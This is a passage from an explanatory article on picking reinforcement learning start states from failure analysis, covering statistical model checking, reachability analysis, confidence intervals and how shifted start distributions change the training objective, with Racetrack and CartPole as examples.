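# Choosing reinforcement learning start states from verification and failure analysis

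## Start states in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Training usually comes in episodes, such as single games or drives, each of which begins in a start state. This state is most often treated as part of the task, but a few research groups have adjusted it during training. They use statistical tests or formal proofs to search for situations in which the agent still fails, then begin more of the later episodes in or near those situations.

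The main reason to choose start states from verification and failure analysis is safety. Ordinary training aims for good average performance, and an agent can achieve that while failing almost every time from a few states.

### The basic terms, on a racetrack

Racetrack is a pen-and-paper game that AI researchers adopted as a test problem. The rules vary slightly between papers; these come from *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), by Timo Gros and colleagues. A car has to cross a grid whose cells are free, wall or goal line. Its position and velocity are each a pair of whole numbers. At every step the driver may change each part of the velocity by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine options. The ground is slippery, so with a fixed probability (the noise) the change fails and the velocity stays the same. The car then moves in a straight line to its new cell. The episode ends if that line meets a wall,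 which counts as a crash, or the goal line, which counts as a win.

The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, here the four numbers for position and velocity. An *action* is one of the nine options. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. Suppose the car is in a corridor one cell wide, moving at speed 2, with a wall three cells ahead, and the driver brakes. If the brakes work, the car moves forward one cell at speed 1 and can still stop. If they fail, it slides two cells and the wall is directly in front. It will then crash on the next step whatever the driver does, because even perfect braking only slows it to speed 1. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* uses 50 percent noise on two of its three maps. At that level, there is an even chance that the crash becomes unavoidable one step before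 it happens.

A *reward* is a number that the agent receives for a transition. In this version of Racetrack, reaching the goal brings 100, a crash brings −50, and a step spent standing still without trying to accelerate brings −5. Every other step brings nothing. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, is 0.99 in these experiments. At this value, a car that reaches the goal on its 20th step has a return of about 83, and one that takes 60 steps has about 55. Discounting therefore favours reaching the goal quickly, although no rule directly penalises slowness.

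A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and it is now usually a neural network. It can give either a single action or a probability for each action. The *value function* V(s) is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows its policy. These definitions are standard, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives essentially the same ones.

The rewards are an imperfect stand-in for the real aim, which is a high probability of reaching the goal without a crash. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else would match that aim, but on a large map a beginner hardly ever reaches the goal, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. The rewards of 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing are a substitute. Without discounting, trying for the goal is better than driving in circles forever, which earns 0, if the chance of success exceeds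 one third. With a crash penalty of 200, the threshold rises to two thirds, so from difficult cells the agent does better never to try. When Gros's team set high penalties, the policy did learn to drive in circles. It is therefore useful to distinguish the return from *failure*, the violation of a stated property, such as by crashing or not reaching the goal in time. In a noisy game, each state has a probability of leading to failure.

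### The objective is an average over start states

Ding's formal definition of a decision problem lists states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor. It does not specify where episodes begin. The definition in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* does, by adding a *start distribution* μ, the probabilities with which episodes begin in each state. On their maps the car may start on any free cell, each with equal probability and always at velocity zero. With μ in hand, one can write down what training tries to maximise:

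J = Σ μ(s) · V(s)

The objective is the sum of the values of all start states, each weighted by how often episodes begin there. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) uses the same objective in slightly different notation, and so does most work in the field.

A start state with a small probability μ(s) contributes little to the objective J, however badly the agent does there. A state in which no episode begins matters only to the extent that the agent reaches it from other states. For example, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, used a stricter version of Racetrack in which the car always starts from one of two cells in a corner of the map. A standard agent explored too little of the map during training, and afterward it reached the goal only half the time.

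The task's own start distribution is called the *original* start distribution, to distinguish it from any other start distribution used for training.

### How agents learn from episodes

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates are correct, the best policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are worthless at first, and during an episode the agent mostly takes the action that currently looks best and sometimes a random one. With the settings in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the share of random actions falls from 99 to 5 percent over roughly the first 3,000 episodes. The algorithm records the state, action, reward r and next state s′ of each step in a *replay buffer*. To learn, it draws a random batch from the buffer and moves each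 estimate Q(s, a) some way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. (An older copy of the network supplies the second term, because otherwise the target would shift with every update.) The batch is random because consecutive steps of one drive are similar and the training procedure assumes independent examples. Start states affect learning through the buffer, which can hold only what the agent has encountered in some episode. In these experiments the buffer had room for 100 million records, and 110,000 episodes of at most 100 steps produce at most 11 million, so no record was ever dropped and new start states could only reduce the share of older records in the buffer.

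Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy network gives a probability for each action, and after a batch of episodes the algorithm raises the probabilities of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the others. A second network, the critic, provides the expectation by learning to estimate V(s). The most familiar policy-gradient method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its distinguishing feature is a clipped loss, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous value in a single update. *RL-LLM-DT* (2024) outlines the full loss, which adds the critic's squared error and an entropy term that encourages the policy to keep trying different actions. PPO learns from episodes that the current policy has just produced and then discards them, so a new start distribution takes full effect with the next batch. States that the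 new episodes no longer reach also disappear from training at once, and the agent may lose skills it once had there, which is usually called *forgetting*.

### How a good average can hide a dead end

A map might have 200 free cells, ten of them in a dead-end street that the car can leave only by first driving away from the goal. If the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.95 from each of the 190 ordinary cells and 0.05 from each of the ten in the street, its average over the map is still 0.905. Suppose further training raises the probability in the street to 0.60. This is a large improvement for a car that starts there, but it raises the average by less than three percentage points. If the same training also lowered the probability by three points in each ordinary cell, the average would fall to 0.904, and the better-rounded policy would be rated worse.

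The numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in experiments. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* compares a refined form of deep Q-learning with two variants that gave extra training to weak regions, using a map called Maze. All three had about the same return averaged over the whole map, but the two variants did clearly better in the dead ends and other hard spots. Gros's team designed the map to bring out this problem, and they report the best of several training runs. A low value in a dead end also doesn't prove that the policy is bad, since even a perfect policy sometimes crashes on slippery ground. But the variants drove the same car on the same map with the same kind of network, so their better results from those cells indicate that part of the original agent's failure was avoidable.

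The original agent lacked what the paper calls *local robustness*, which means good performance from every region of the state space, not only on average. On another map, River, ordinary deep Q-learning visited the cells fairly evenly during training. It visited those in the dead-end street somewhat more often than the rest, because a car in there has to turn around. Even coverage was apparently not enough for the agent to learn the hardest part of the map.

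The same problem occurs outside mazes, even when the reward reflects the real goal. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) studied CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. An episode fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, and the reward already accounts for both. The study took policies with nearly the maximum average return and tried to prove that each would stay safe for 200 steps from every permitted start. None could be proved safe for that long, and for one policy the proof reached only 27 steps. The method is conservative and may fail to prove that a safe policy is safe, so this result does not mean that the policy fails at step 28. But its nearly perfect average return gave no assurance of safety beyond step 27.

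### Changing where training begins

If the objective is a weighted average, an obvious thing to try is to change the weights. The project page for *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, an earlier technique for analysing trained networks, has a heat map of a racetrack that gives the chance of safely reaching the goal from each cell. The chances are lower on the left side of the track, and the page suggests retraining the network in such weak areas. Repeat that and one has the whole idea in a loop:

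1. Train the agent for a while.
2. Find the states from which its current policy fails.
3. Change the start distribution so that more episodes begin there.
4. Train again, and go back to the second step.

The second step can use statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of failure from many simulated runs, or reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the agent can reach. The loop has to repeat because the policy changes. By the third round, the agent may easily handle a street where it kept failing in the first, while another corner has become the place where it fails most.

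The loop does not change the rewards, the available actions or the rules of the environment. A *shield*, another common safety device, instead blocks actions that lead into unsafe states, and it has to be computed beforehand from a model of the environment. Changing the start states needs no such computation, but it does not protect the agent during training. If anything, an agent that keeps starting in the states where it performs worst will crash more often for a time, which is tolerable in a simulator.

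### The need to reset

A simulator is also needed to put the environment into a chosen state at the start of an episode, an operation known as a *reset*. In Racetrack this takes four numbers. A reset is slightly more complicated in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* has a version with six obstacles that move at random. A reset there must set the agent's cell, the direction it faces and the positions of the obstacles to recreate an exact situation, such as the agent in a narrow passage with an obstacle approaching.

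The chosen state should also be one that can really occur. One can set a car to speed 9 in the middle of a tight bend, but if no drive could produce that situation, practising it is probably a waste of time. Starting only at velocity zero avoids this problem, but then one can choose only the corner where the car crashes, not the moment when it enters that corner too fast.

Some environments offer no way to load a state. For these, Gros and colleagues note in their work with the two-cell start, one can borrow a method from the exploration algorithm Go-Explore. A separate policy, trained to reach any given target state, first drives the agent there, and the real episode begins on arrival. This takes extra steps, and on slippery ground the agent may miss the target or crash on the way. The risk is presumably greatest for the dangerous states that one most wants to practise.

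A physical robot has all of these problems at once. Its state includes velocities as well as positions. A technician can lean a pole at ten degrees, but can hardly release it at that angle with exactly the right rate of fall while the cart is already moving, and then repeat this several thousand times. Much of the state, such as the temperature of a motor, the slack in a joint or the grip of a tyre, may be hard to measure, let alone restore. The chosen start states are also, by design, the ones from which the robot tends to fall over or hit something. The experiments in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, in *VESPA*, and with the two-cell start all took place in simulation.

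## How the states where a policy fails are found

A simulator that can load any state lets training begin anywhere, but it doesn't identify which states need extra practice. The simplest way to find them is to pause training for an *evaluation stage*, start many episodes from one state and count how many fail. The alternative is to calculate everything that can happen from a region of states at once, which can produce a proof but requires much more knowledge of the environment.

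### Simulating the policy from a chosen state

Two things decide how a drive on the racetrack goes: the driver's actions and the slippery ground. Hold the policy fixed, so that it always takes the same action in the same state, and chance enters only through the ground. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(s) for the policy's action in s. The next state then has the probability

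P(s′ | s) = T(s′ | s, π(s))

Because no choice remains in this formula, the result is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The chain has a single probability of failure from each start state. Calculating that probability exactly requires going through all the states, which is impractical for large systems. Statistical model checking instead estimates it from simulated runs, with a stated error bound and confidence.

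Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, applied the method to policies that are deep neural networks. Their program passes the current state to the network, gets an action, draws the outcome at random, and repeats this until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has made 10,000 steps. The network can remain a black box. Each call to it took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. Memory use does not grow with the number of states, which was almost 150 million on the largest map.

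The team measured the probability of ever crashing and the probability of reaching the goal without a crash, starting from every free cell at velocity zero. The second is the stricter test, because a car that stays still avoids crashing but doesn't reach the goal. Plotting the results on the map shows where the policy is weak. On the smallest of three maps, the crash probability was mostly below 10 percent, but on the other two it exceeded 50 percent over sizeable areas.

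On maps of moderate size, an exhaustive calculation can show how much of this risk is unavoidable. One stress test raised the noise from the 20 percent used in training to 50 percent. The network came close to the optimum only near the goal line, so at least part of its failure elsewhere was avoidable.

The maps also showed a local drop in performance that was not visible in the training curve. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes on one track, the average return rose slightly to its highest value, while the chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start of the track fell below 25 percent. An engineer with only the training curve would have kept the later network without noticing this drop.

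### The number of runs

Suppose the true failure probability from a state is p, and that n independent runs give an observed share of failures p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded random numbers, limits the chance that the estimate is too high by ε or more:

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most twice as large. To keep this chance below a chosen risk δ, one needs

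2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. An error of 0.05 requires 3.689/0.005, or 738 runs after rounding up. An error of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs, the figure that Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) give in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. Cutting the error to a fifth therefore requires 25 times as many runs. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the map or the complexity of the network, although longer episodes make each run take more computation.

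These runs must be repeated for every start state. A map with 200 free cells needs 147,600 runs at an error of 0.05, more than the 110,000 episodes of a whole training run in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*. The confidence also applies to each cell separately. At 95 percent, as many as ten of the 200 estimates could on average be off by more than the stated error. Being 95 percent sure of all 200 together is possible by dividing the permitted 5 percent risk by 200, which raises the number of runs to 1,798 per cell. This is probably excessive for choosing start states, because a wrong estimate only sends some training episodes to a cell that did not need them.

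Some programs stop as soon as the outcomes allow a confident answer, so their computing time also depends on the policy. Gros and colleagues found that policies early in training were quick to analyse, because they crash almost at once, and so were well-trained policies, whose runs nearly all reach the goal. Half-trained policies took longest, which is a drawback for a method meant to measure policies partway through training. The team's study of how computing time scales took 158,377 processing hours, although the work is easy to spread over many machines.

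### Sound and approximate intervals

Hoeffding's bound is valid but requires more runs than necessary when each run has only two outcomes. The Clopper–Pearson interval instead uses the exact probabilities of the possible failure counts. Its upper end is the largest failure probability p at which seeing so few failures would still have a probability of δ/2, and its lower end is the smallest p at which seeing so many would. Budde's team calculate that it needs at most 9,701 runs where Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445.

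Hoeffding's bound and the Clopper–Pearson interval differ most when failures are rare. If 738 runs contain no failure, Hoeffding's bound allows a true failure probability of up to 5 percent. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the same data, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = δ/2 for p, is 0.5 percent. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares several such methods and also finds Clopper–Pearson best for probabilities near 0 and 1.

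Both methods are *sound*, meaning that at least 95 percent of the intervals they produce will contain the true p, whatever its value. Many popular methods are only approximate. The textbook normal interval, for example, assumes that the error of the estimate follows a bell curve. Its coverage is roughly 95 percent on average over all values of p, but falls well short near 0 and 1. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of black-box policies, therefore uses Clopper–Pearson. It also draws a new start state and new noise for every episode, because the guarantee requires independent runs.

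Budde and colleagues give an example in which a large reward arrives only with a low probability. Nominal 95 percent confidence intervals, each computed from 500 runs, contained the true expected reward just 39 percent of the time. Their settings imply that the reward has a one in a thousand chance of arriving in each run, so 61 percent of 500-run samples miss it, and the normal interval for those samples shrinks to the single point zero. The same calculation applies to a rare crash.

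A program can also become unsound if it checks the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough, because it tends to stop when chance has made the interval too narrow. Of the existing tools Budde's team examined, ten can run until they reach a requested precision for a probability, and only two of those used a sound method by default.

### PyDSMC and environments without a formal model

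The program behind the racetrack maps needs a description of the environment in a formal modelling language. Most reinforcement learning benchmarks have no such description. They are ordinary programs that follow Gymnasium, a standard interface with one function to start an episode and another to carry out a step. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package that does statistical model checking through these two functions alone. The user writes a function that decides from the record of an episode whether a property held, then sets either the desired precision or a limit on runs or computing time, and the package picks a suitable statistical method. Measuring one particular state still requires resetting the environment to it.

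In one example, a Minigrid agent has to reach a goal among three moving obstacles. It succeeded in 49 percent of episodes, with an estimated collision probability of 0 and an average episode length of 112 steps. The team concluded that the agent often stands still until time runs out. The failures found therefore depend on the property being checked. If only collisions count as failures, this agent has no weak states to practise, but if not reaching the goal counts, about half of its episodes fail.

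By default, PyDSMC uses approximate methods, and the user has to request sound ones. The collision estimate came from a normal interval and was treated as settled after 1,000 episodes. But even if none of 1,000 episodes has a collision, the true collision probability could be as high as 0.37 percent at 95 percent confidence. Sound methods can produce very wide intervals when the quantity is a return. For the video game Breakout, where scores can range from 0 to 864, 10,000 episodes gave an average discounted return of 1.55 and a sound interval from 1.52 to 13.28. The upper end is high because the sample could have missed a few enormous scores. Probabilities avoid this problem because they cannot exceed 1.

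Gros and colleagues also used the package to check whether separate evaluation is necessary, since training already records returns. On several benchmarks, the training curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval of the separately measured performance. The two can differ because training episodes include random exploratory actions and the policy changes while the data accumulate. The network at the peak of the training curve also performed well below the best network from training. These were examples rather than a survey, and the team found a few cases in which the two curves agreed.

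### Following whole sets of states

When a state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, simulation can never try every start. Reachability analysis tracks entire sets instead. Let S₀ be the set of permitted start states and f the rule that gives the next state for a state and an action. Then

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

contains exactly the states in which the agent can be after i + 1 steps. If none of the sets up to Sₙ includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe for n steps from every start.

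The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so a verifier encloses them in simpler shapes. In *VESPA*, the CartPole study, König and colleagues mostly used boxes, which give a lower and upper limit for each number in the state. Their policies are decision trees, which compare one number at a time with a threshold until they reach an action. The verifier splits any box that straddles a threshold and moves each piece forward under the action the tree chooses for it.

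Boxes lose the relationships between variables, such as position and speed. For example, a cart starts between positions 0 and 1, with a speed between 0 and 1. It drives forward for one step, then back for one step at the same speed, so it always ends where it began. After the first step, the box contains positions from 0 to 2 and speeds from 0 to 1, but it no longer records that a cart at position 0 must have speed 0. Subtracting the speed in the second step therefore gives positions from −1 to 2, although the true range is 0 to 1. If there were a cliff edge at −0.5, the verifier would warn of a fall that cannot happen.

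At each step, the verifier uses *over-approximation* to compute an enclosure, a set that contains every state the agent can reach and possibly some it can't. Each step starts from the previous enclosure, so no reachable state is lost. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, this proves that no real episode can reach one. If an enclosure does contain unsafe states, the policy may still be safe, because the agent may never be able to reach that part of the enclosure. The verifier traces that part back a few steps to find a *counterexample region*, a set of states from which it could not rule out a later violation. *VESPA* uses states from these regions as start states for further training.

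A zonotope, a shape with slanted sides, would keep the link between position and speed in the cart example. But cutting a zonotope at a threshold usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope and needs a new, looser enclosure. The team kept boxes for CartPole, where the trees switch actions often, and used zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

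The false alarm rate differed between the two tasks. On MountainCarContinuous, the verifier failed to prove success for 2,737 start regions. The team simulated 1,024 episodes from each region and found a real failure in 98.6 percent of the regions. On CartPole, a single step made the verifier's box only slightly too wide, with a median excess of at most 0.02 percent of the box's width, but the excess builds up over many steps. In 21 cases, the team divided the start states that led to the first alarm into 16 smaller boxes and verified each separately. In 16 of these cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step that had raised the alarm, so the alarm at that step was false. A false alarm is less serious when choosing start states than in certification, because the agent only spends some practice on a state that was already safe.

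The proof covers only a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, and it applies to a model of the environment, so it requires knowing the rule f. The number of boxes also grows as the trees split them. CartPole verifications took a median of three minutes on a powerful graphics processor, and many runs ended only because they ran out of memory.

Randomness is also difficult to handle with sets, because they don't include probabilities. A verifier can account for every possible disturbance, but it then treats a crash with a one-in-a-billion chance the same as a certain one. On the slippery racetrack, the brakes could in principle fail at every step, so the verifier would label almost any car heading towards a wall "unsafe". Simulation is more useful for such tasks.

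Neural networks are harder to analyse than trees because they have no simple thresholds to split on. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle. They write that some solvers propagate sets of states through the system quickly but too imprecisely, while others translate the network and environment into a single optimisation problem that becomes unmanageable for large networks. Their own method puts upper and lower linear bounds on both the network and the environment, and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. They report significant improvements over earlier solvers, but scalability remains an obstacle.

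### Checking single decisions of a network

*Open-loop* verification checks the policy network without the environment, which takes less computation than checking the two together in a *closed loop*. The user supplies a precondition, which is a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes acceptable outputs. For a robot, the precondition could be that the right-hand sensor reports an obstacle very close by, and the postcondition that the network does not choose to turn right. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) outline the procedure in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*. The verifier passes the input intervals through the network layer by layer to compute bounds that contain every possible output. If all outputs within the bounds are acceptable, every input in the region produces an acceptable output. Otherwise the verifier splits the region and checks the parts, because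 the bounds may have been too loose.

A verifier can measure how much of the region violates the condition instead of stopping at the first violation. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers ProVe, a tool that splits the region until the ranges of the competing outputs no longer overlap, so that each part clearly satisfies or violates the condition. The violation rate is the share of the region taken up by the violating parts. It gives a training method more information than a bare "unsafe" result. Computing it requires no knowledge of how the environment behaves, but it does require the network's weights, and someone must specify which action is wrong in which situation.

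The rate is a share of volume, not a probability of failure. It gives the same weight to every combination of sensor readings in the region, including some that may never occur. One bad decision also doesn't always cause a crash, because the robot may still have time to turn away at the next step. Conversely, a car can enter a corner too fast after a series of decisions that were each acceptable.

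Software for open-loop checks is comparatively mature and has an annual competition. The report on the latest one, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), includes CORA, which can also handle the closed loop. Policies with a memory remain difficult because their decisions depend on internal numbers carried over from earlier steps. A set containing every conceivable memory state is often too large to give a definite answer. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) run the policy to find out which memory states can plausibly occur. They then estimate the probability of a violation with a statistical error bound, rather than giving an absolute proof.

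### Twelve failures in 100 million starts

A CartPole policy can have a high average return and still fail. Six policies could not be proved safe for 200 steps, although each had an average return of at least 490 out of a possible 500 over 30 episodes. All six passed verification for the first ten steps, the horizon that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama had used in 2018. For two of them, both decision trees, König and colleagues also found real episodes that ended in failure before step 200. The only evidence against the other four is the missing proof, which could be due to false alarms or a lack of memory.

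One of the two trees failed from just 12 of 100 million randomly drawn starts, a probability of about 1.2 in ten million. The chance that 1,000 test episodes include at least one such start is

1 − (1 − 0.00000012)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012

or about 1 in 8,300. Twelve is a small count, and a 95 percent interval around it puts the odds somewhere between 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 16,000. For a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure, a tester would need about 25 million episodes. Estimating the probability to within one in ten million by Hoeffding's bound would take 184 trillion.

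The failures are also hard to detect from the average return. CartPole gives one point per step, up to 500 per episode, so twelve failed episodes in 100 million lower the average by at most 0.00006 points. Ordinary training is also unlikely to correct the fault, because a run of 100,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 80 chance of ever beginning in one of the failing start states.

Such a rare failure hardly matters for a toy cart, but a controller that starts up millions of times a day would fail regularly. The team could draw 100 million starts because simulating CartPole takes very little compute. With a slow simulator, it is more practical to narrow the search with reachability analysis and then run episodes from inside the suspicious regions, as the team did on MountainCarContinuous. Fuzzing and search-based testing also look for individual failures, but finding none does not show that the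 untested states are safe.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Main cost | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | The failure probability from a chosen state, within a stated error and confidence if the interval is sound | A simulator that can load the state | Hundreds to thousands of runs per state | Very rare failures and unmeasured states |
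| Reachability analysis | "Safe" is a proof for every start in the region, up to the horizon | A known model of the environment and access to the policy's structure | Memory, which grows with the horizon, the policy and the number of state variables | Failures after the horizon, and how likely a failure is |
| Input-output verification | A proof about each single decision in a region, or the share of the region that violates the condition | The network's weights and a rule for acceptable actions | Repeated splitting of the region | Failures that build up over several acceptable decisions |

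## What an agent optimises when its start states change

Most methods that find failures use them in the same way: some training episodes begin in the states where the agent failed, and the rest begin where they did before. Let μ be the original start distribution and ν the distribution over failure starts. If a share p of the episodes uses ν, training as a whole uses

m(s) = (1 − p) · μ(s) + p · ν(s)

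The objective J is an average of values weighted by the start distribution, so it splits in the same proportions:

J(m) = (1 − p) · J(μ) + p · J(ν)

This *mixed objective* is (1 − p) times the performance from the original starts plus p times the performance from the failure starts. König and colleagues set p to 0.5 and give each counterexample region the same probability, so small regions get as much practice as large ones. Marzari and colleagues call the share ε and lower it steadily during training, so their objective moves back towards the original one. Their proof that updates keep improving the policy also concerns the mixed objective. The formula also covers methods that have no separate set of failure starts and just make some of the original starts more likely than others, provided that every original start keeps some of its episodes.

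### One policy can be best from every state

In a finite decision process, a single policy can be the best one from every start state at once. The chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the right move in a corner is the same wherever the car came from. Write V*(s) for the best achievable value from state s and r(s, a) for the expected reward. Then

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

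and a policy that always takes a maximising action achieves V*(s) in every state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, credit this theorem to Bellman and Dreyfus, who published it in 1959.

A policy that is optimal from every state maximises J(μ), J(ν) and every mixture of the two. If the policy class is rich enough to contain such a policy, changing the start states affects only which states the agent learns about and how fast. But a policy must be optimal everywhere to reach the maximum when every state has some chance of being a start. If all episodes begin in one corner, it can reach the maximum and still perform very badly in streets it never enters.

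The theorem also implies that changing the start states cannot fix a faulty reward. Two of the tasks Marzari's team used reward a simulated robot for running fast and apply a small penalty when it breaks a separate speed limit. Restarting near violations reduced both speeding and the return. With unlimited capacity and training time, the agent would settle on whatever speed the reward and penalty favour, regardless of where it started. The safer behaviour must therefore have come from the limits of the network or the course of training, and it might not last if training continued much longer.

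### When one policy has to compromise

Real policies have limited capacity. A small decision tree, for instance, may have to treat two different situations alike. Suppose region A contains 99 percent of the real starts and region B contains 1 percent, and training can produce one of two policies. Policy X always succeeds from A and never from B. Policy Y succeeds 95 percent of the time from A and 90 percent of the time from B.

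| Policy | Success from A | Success from B | Original starts | Mixture with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.925 |

On the original starts, Y scores 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.90, or about 0.950, which is below X's 0.990. If half the episodes start from B and the other half draw their start from the original distribution, X drops to 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, while Y gets 0.5 × 0.950 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925. Y overtakes X once p, the share of episodes assigned to start from B, passes about 4.3 percent. If the policy class were unlimited, there would be no trade-off, because by the theorem some policy does at least as well as X from A and at least as well as Y from B.

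Y isn't obviously the safer policy. In real use X fails in 1 percent of episodes and Y in about 5 percent, so X is preferable if every crash counts equally. There are good reasons to prefer Y if a failure in B is more than 5.5 times as bad as one in A, if the safety requirement applies to each region separately, or if the 1 percent figure is in doubt. Extra training in B favours Y even if none of these conditions holds.

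### When the agent cannot see what makes a start hard

Even with a policy of unlimited capacity, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the start state contains something it cannot observe. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. Training that favours difficult cases will expose the car to a lot of ice, so it learns to drive as if ice were common and drives very slowly in fair weather.

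Suppose driving fast earns a reward of 100 on a dry road and −1,000 on ice, while driving slowly earns 60 on either. If 1 percent of roads are icy, driving fast is the better choice because it earns 89 on average. That average falls to −450 when half of the training episodes have ice. The better choice switches to driving slowly once the share of ice exceeds about 3.6 percent.

Jiang's team also find that the shift leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the agent's observations determine which case it is in and training includes every case that can occur in real use. Racetrack meets the first condition because the driver knows the car's position and velocity. The slippery ground doesn't change the best behaviour either, because the simulator makes a new draw for each slip from the same transition probabilities, however often the car starts in a dead end.

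The team developed SAMPLR to correct training in cases where the condition fails. At each step, it calculates how likely each hidden condition is, given what the agent has seen and the true frequencies, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then simulates the next step under that condition and trains on the result. An agent that has seen no sign of ice therefore learns mainly from dry-road outcomes, even if the road in that episode is icy. The team proved that, in every situation training covers, a policy that is optimal for the corrected objective is also optimal under the true frequencies. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to a given state, as well as knowledge or an estimate of the true frequencies.

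### Why rarely visited states learn slowly

For a fully observed task and a large network, the choice of start states is mainly a question of speed. The reason is visible in the policy gradient, the direction in which a policy-gradient method changes the policy. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number θ(s, a) for each state and action, and a higher number makes the action more likely. Agarwal's team give the gradient as

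∂J / ∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour in s. The factor d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s, with later steps counting for less. If two states have the same room for improvement, but the agent spends 20 percent of its time in one and 0.01 percent in the other, updates for the second are 2,000 times smaller. A neural network shares its parameters among states, but its gradient is still a sum over states weighted by d(s).

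Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning can make this imbalance worse. They describe a task with two states, i and j, where the agent initially spends 80 percent of its time in i and 20 percent in j. As it learns to stay in i, it visits j less often and so learns less about j. The share of time in j falls as low as one in ten million. Meanwhile, the average reward stays almost flat, although the policy could still improve a great deal.

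Their other example is a row of states with the goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that acts at random from the left-hand end takes 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal in a row of n states, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 states. The agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so its estimate of the gradient is zero until then. If an episode starts next to the goal, the same agent reaches it on the first step a third of the time.

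Better estimates would not solve the problem, because the true gradient can also be tiny. Agarwal's team analysed a similar chain with four actions per state, in which the policy chooses the correct action less than a quarter of the time. For a chain of about 600 states, their formula gives a gradient below 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the best possible. An optimiser that stops when the gradient is nearly zero would stop at this policy.

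### Kakade and Langford's case for broad restarts

Kakade and Langford attributed the problem to the objective, which they called "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They proposed training instead on an objective that draws start states from a *restart distribution*, which covers the states more evenly. They note that this requires less than a full model of the environment but much more than a single unbroken stream of experience, in which the agent can never go back.

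They built an algorithm around the idea, conservative policy iteration:

1. Find a second policy that chooses better actions than the current one, on average over the states the agent visits from the restart distribution.
2. Estimate the size of this average advantage from fresh restarts.
3. If it is small, stop.
4. Otherwise, mix a little of the second policy into the current one and go back to the first step.

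The small step in the mixing matters because the second policy is better only on average, and switching to it completely could make things worse. Kakade and Langford proved that, with high probability, every update improves performance from the restart distribution and that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds. The limit doesn't depend on the restart distribution, but the quality of the final policy does. Suppose that at the end no policy has an average advantage of more than e. Then the gap between the best possible performance from the original starts and the actual performance is at most

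e / (1 − γ)² · max over s of [ d*(s) / m(s) ]

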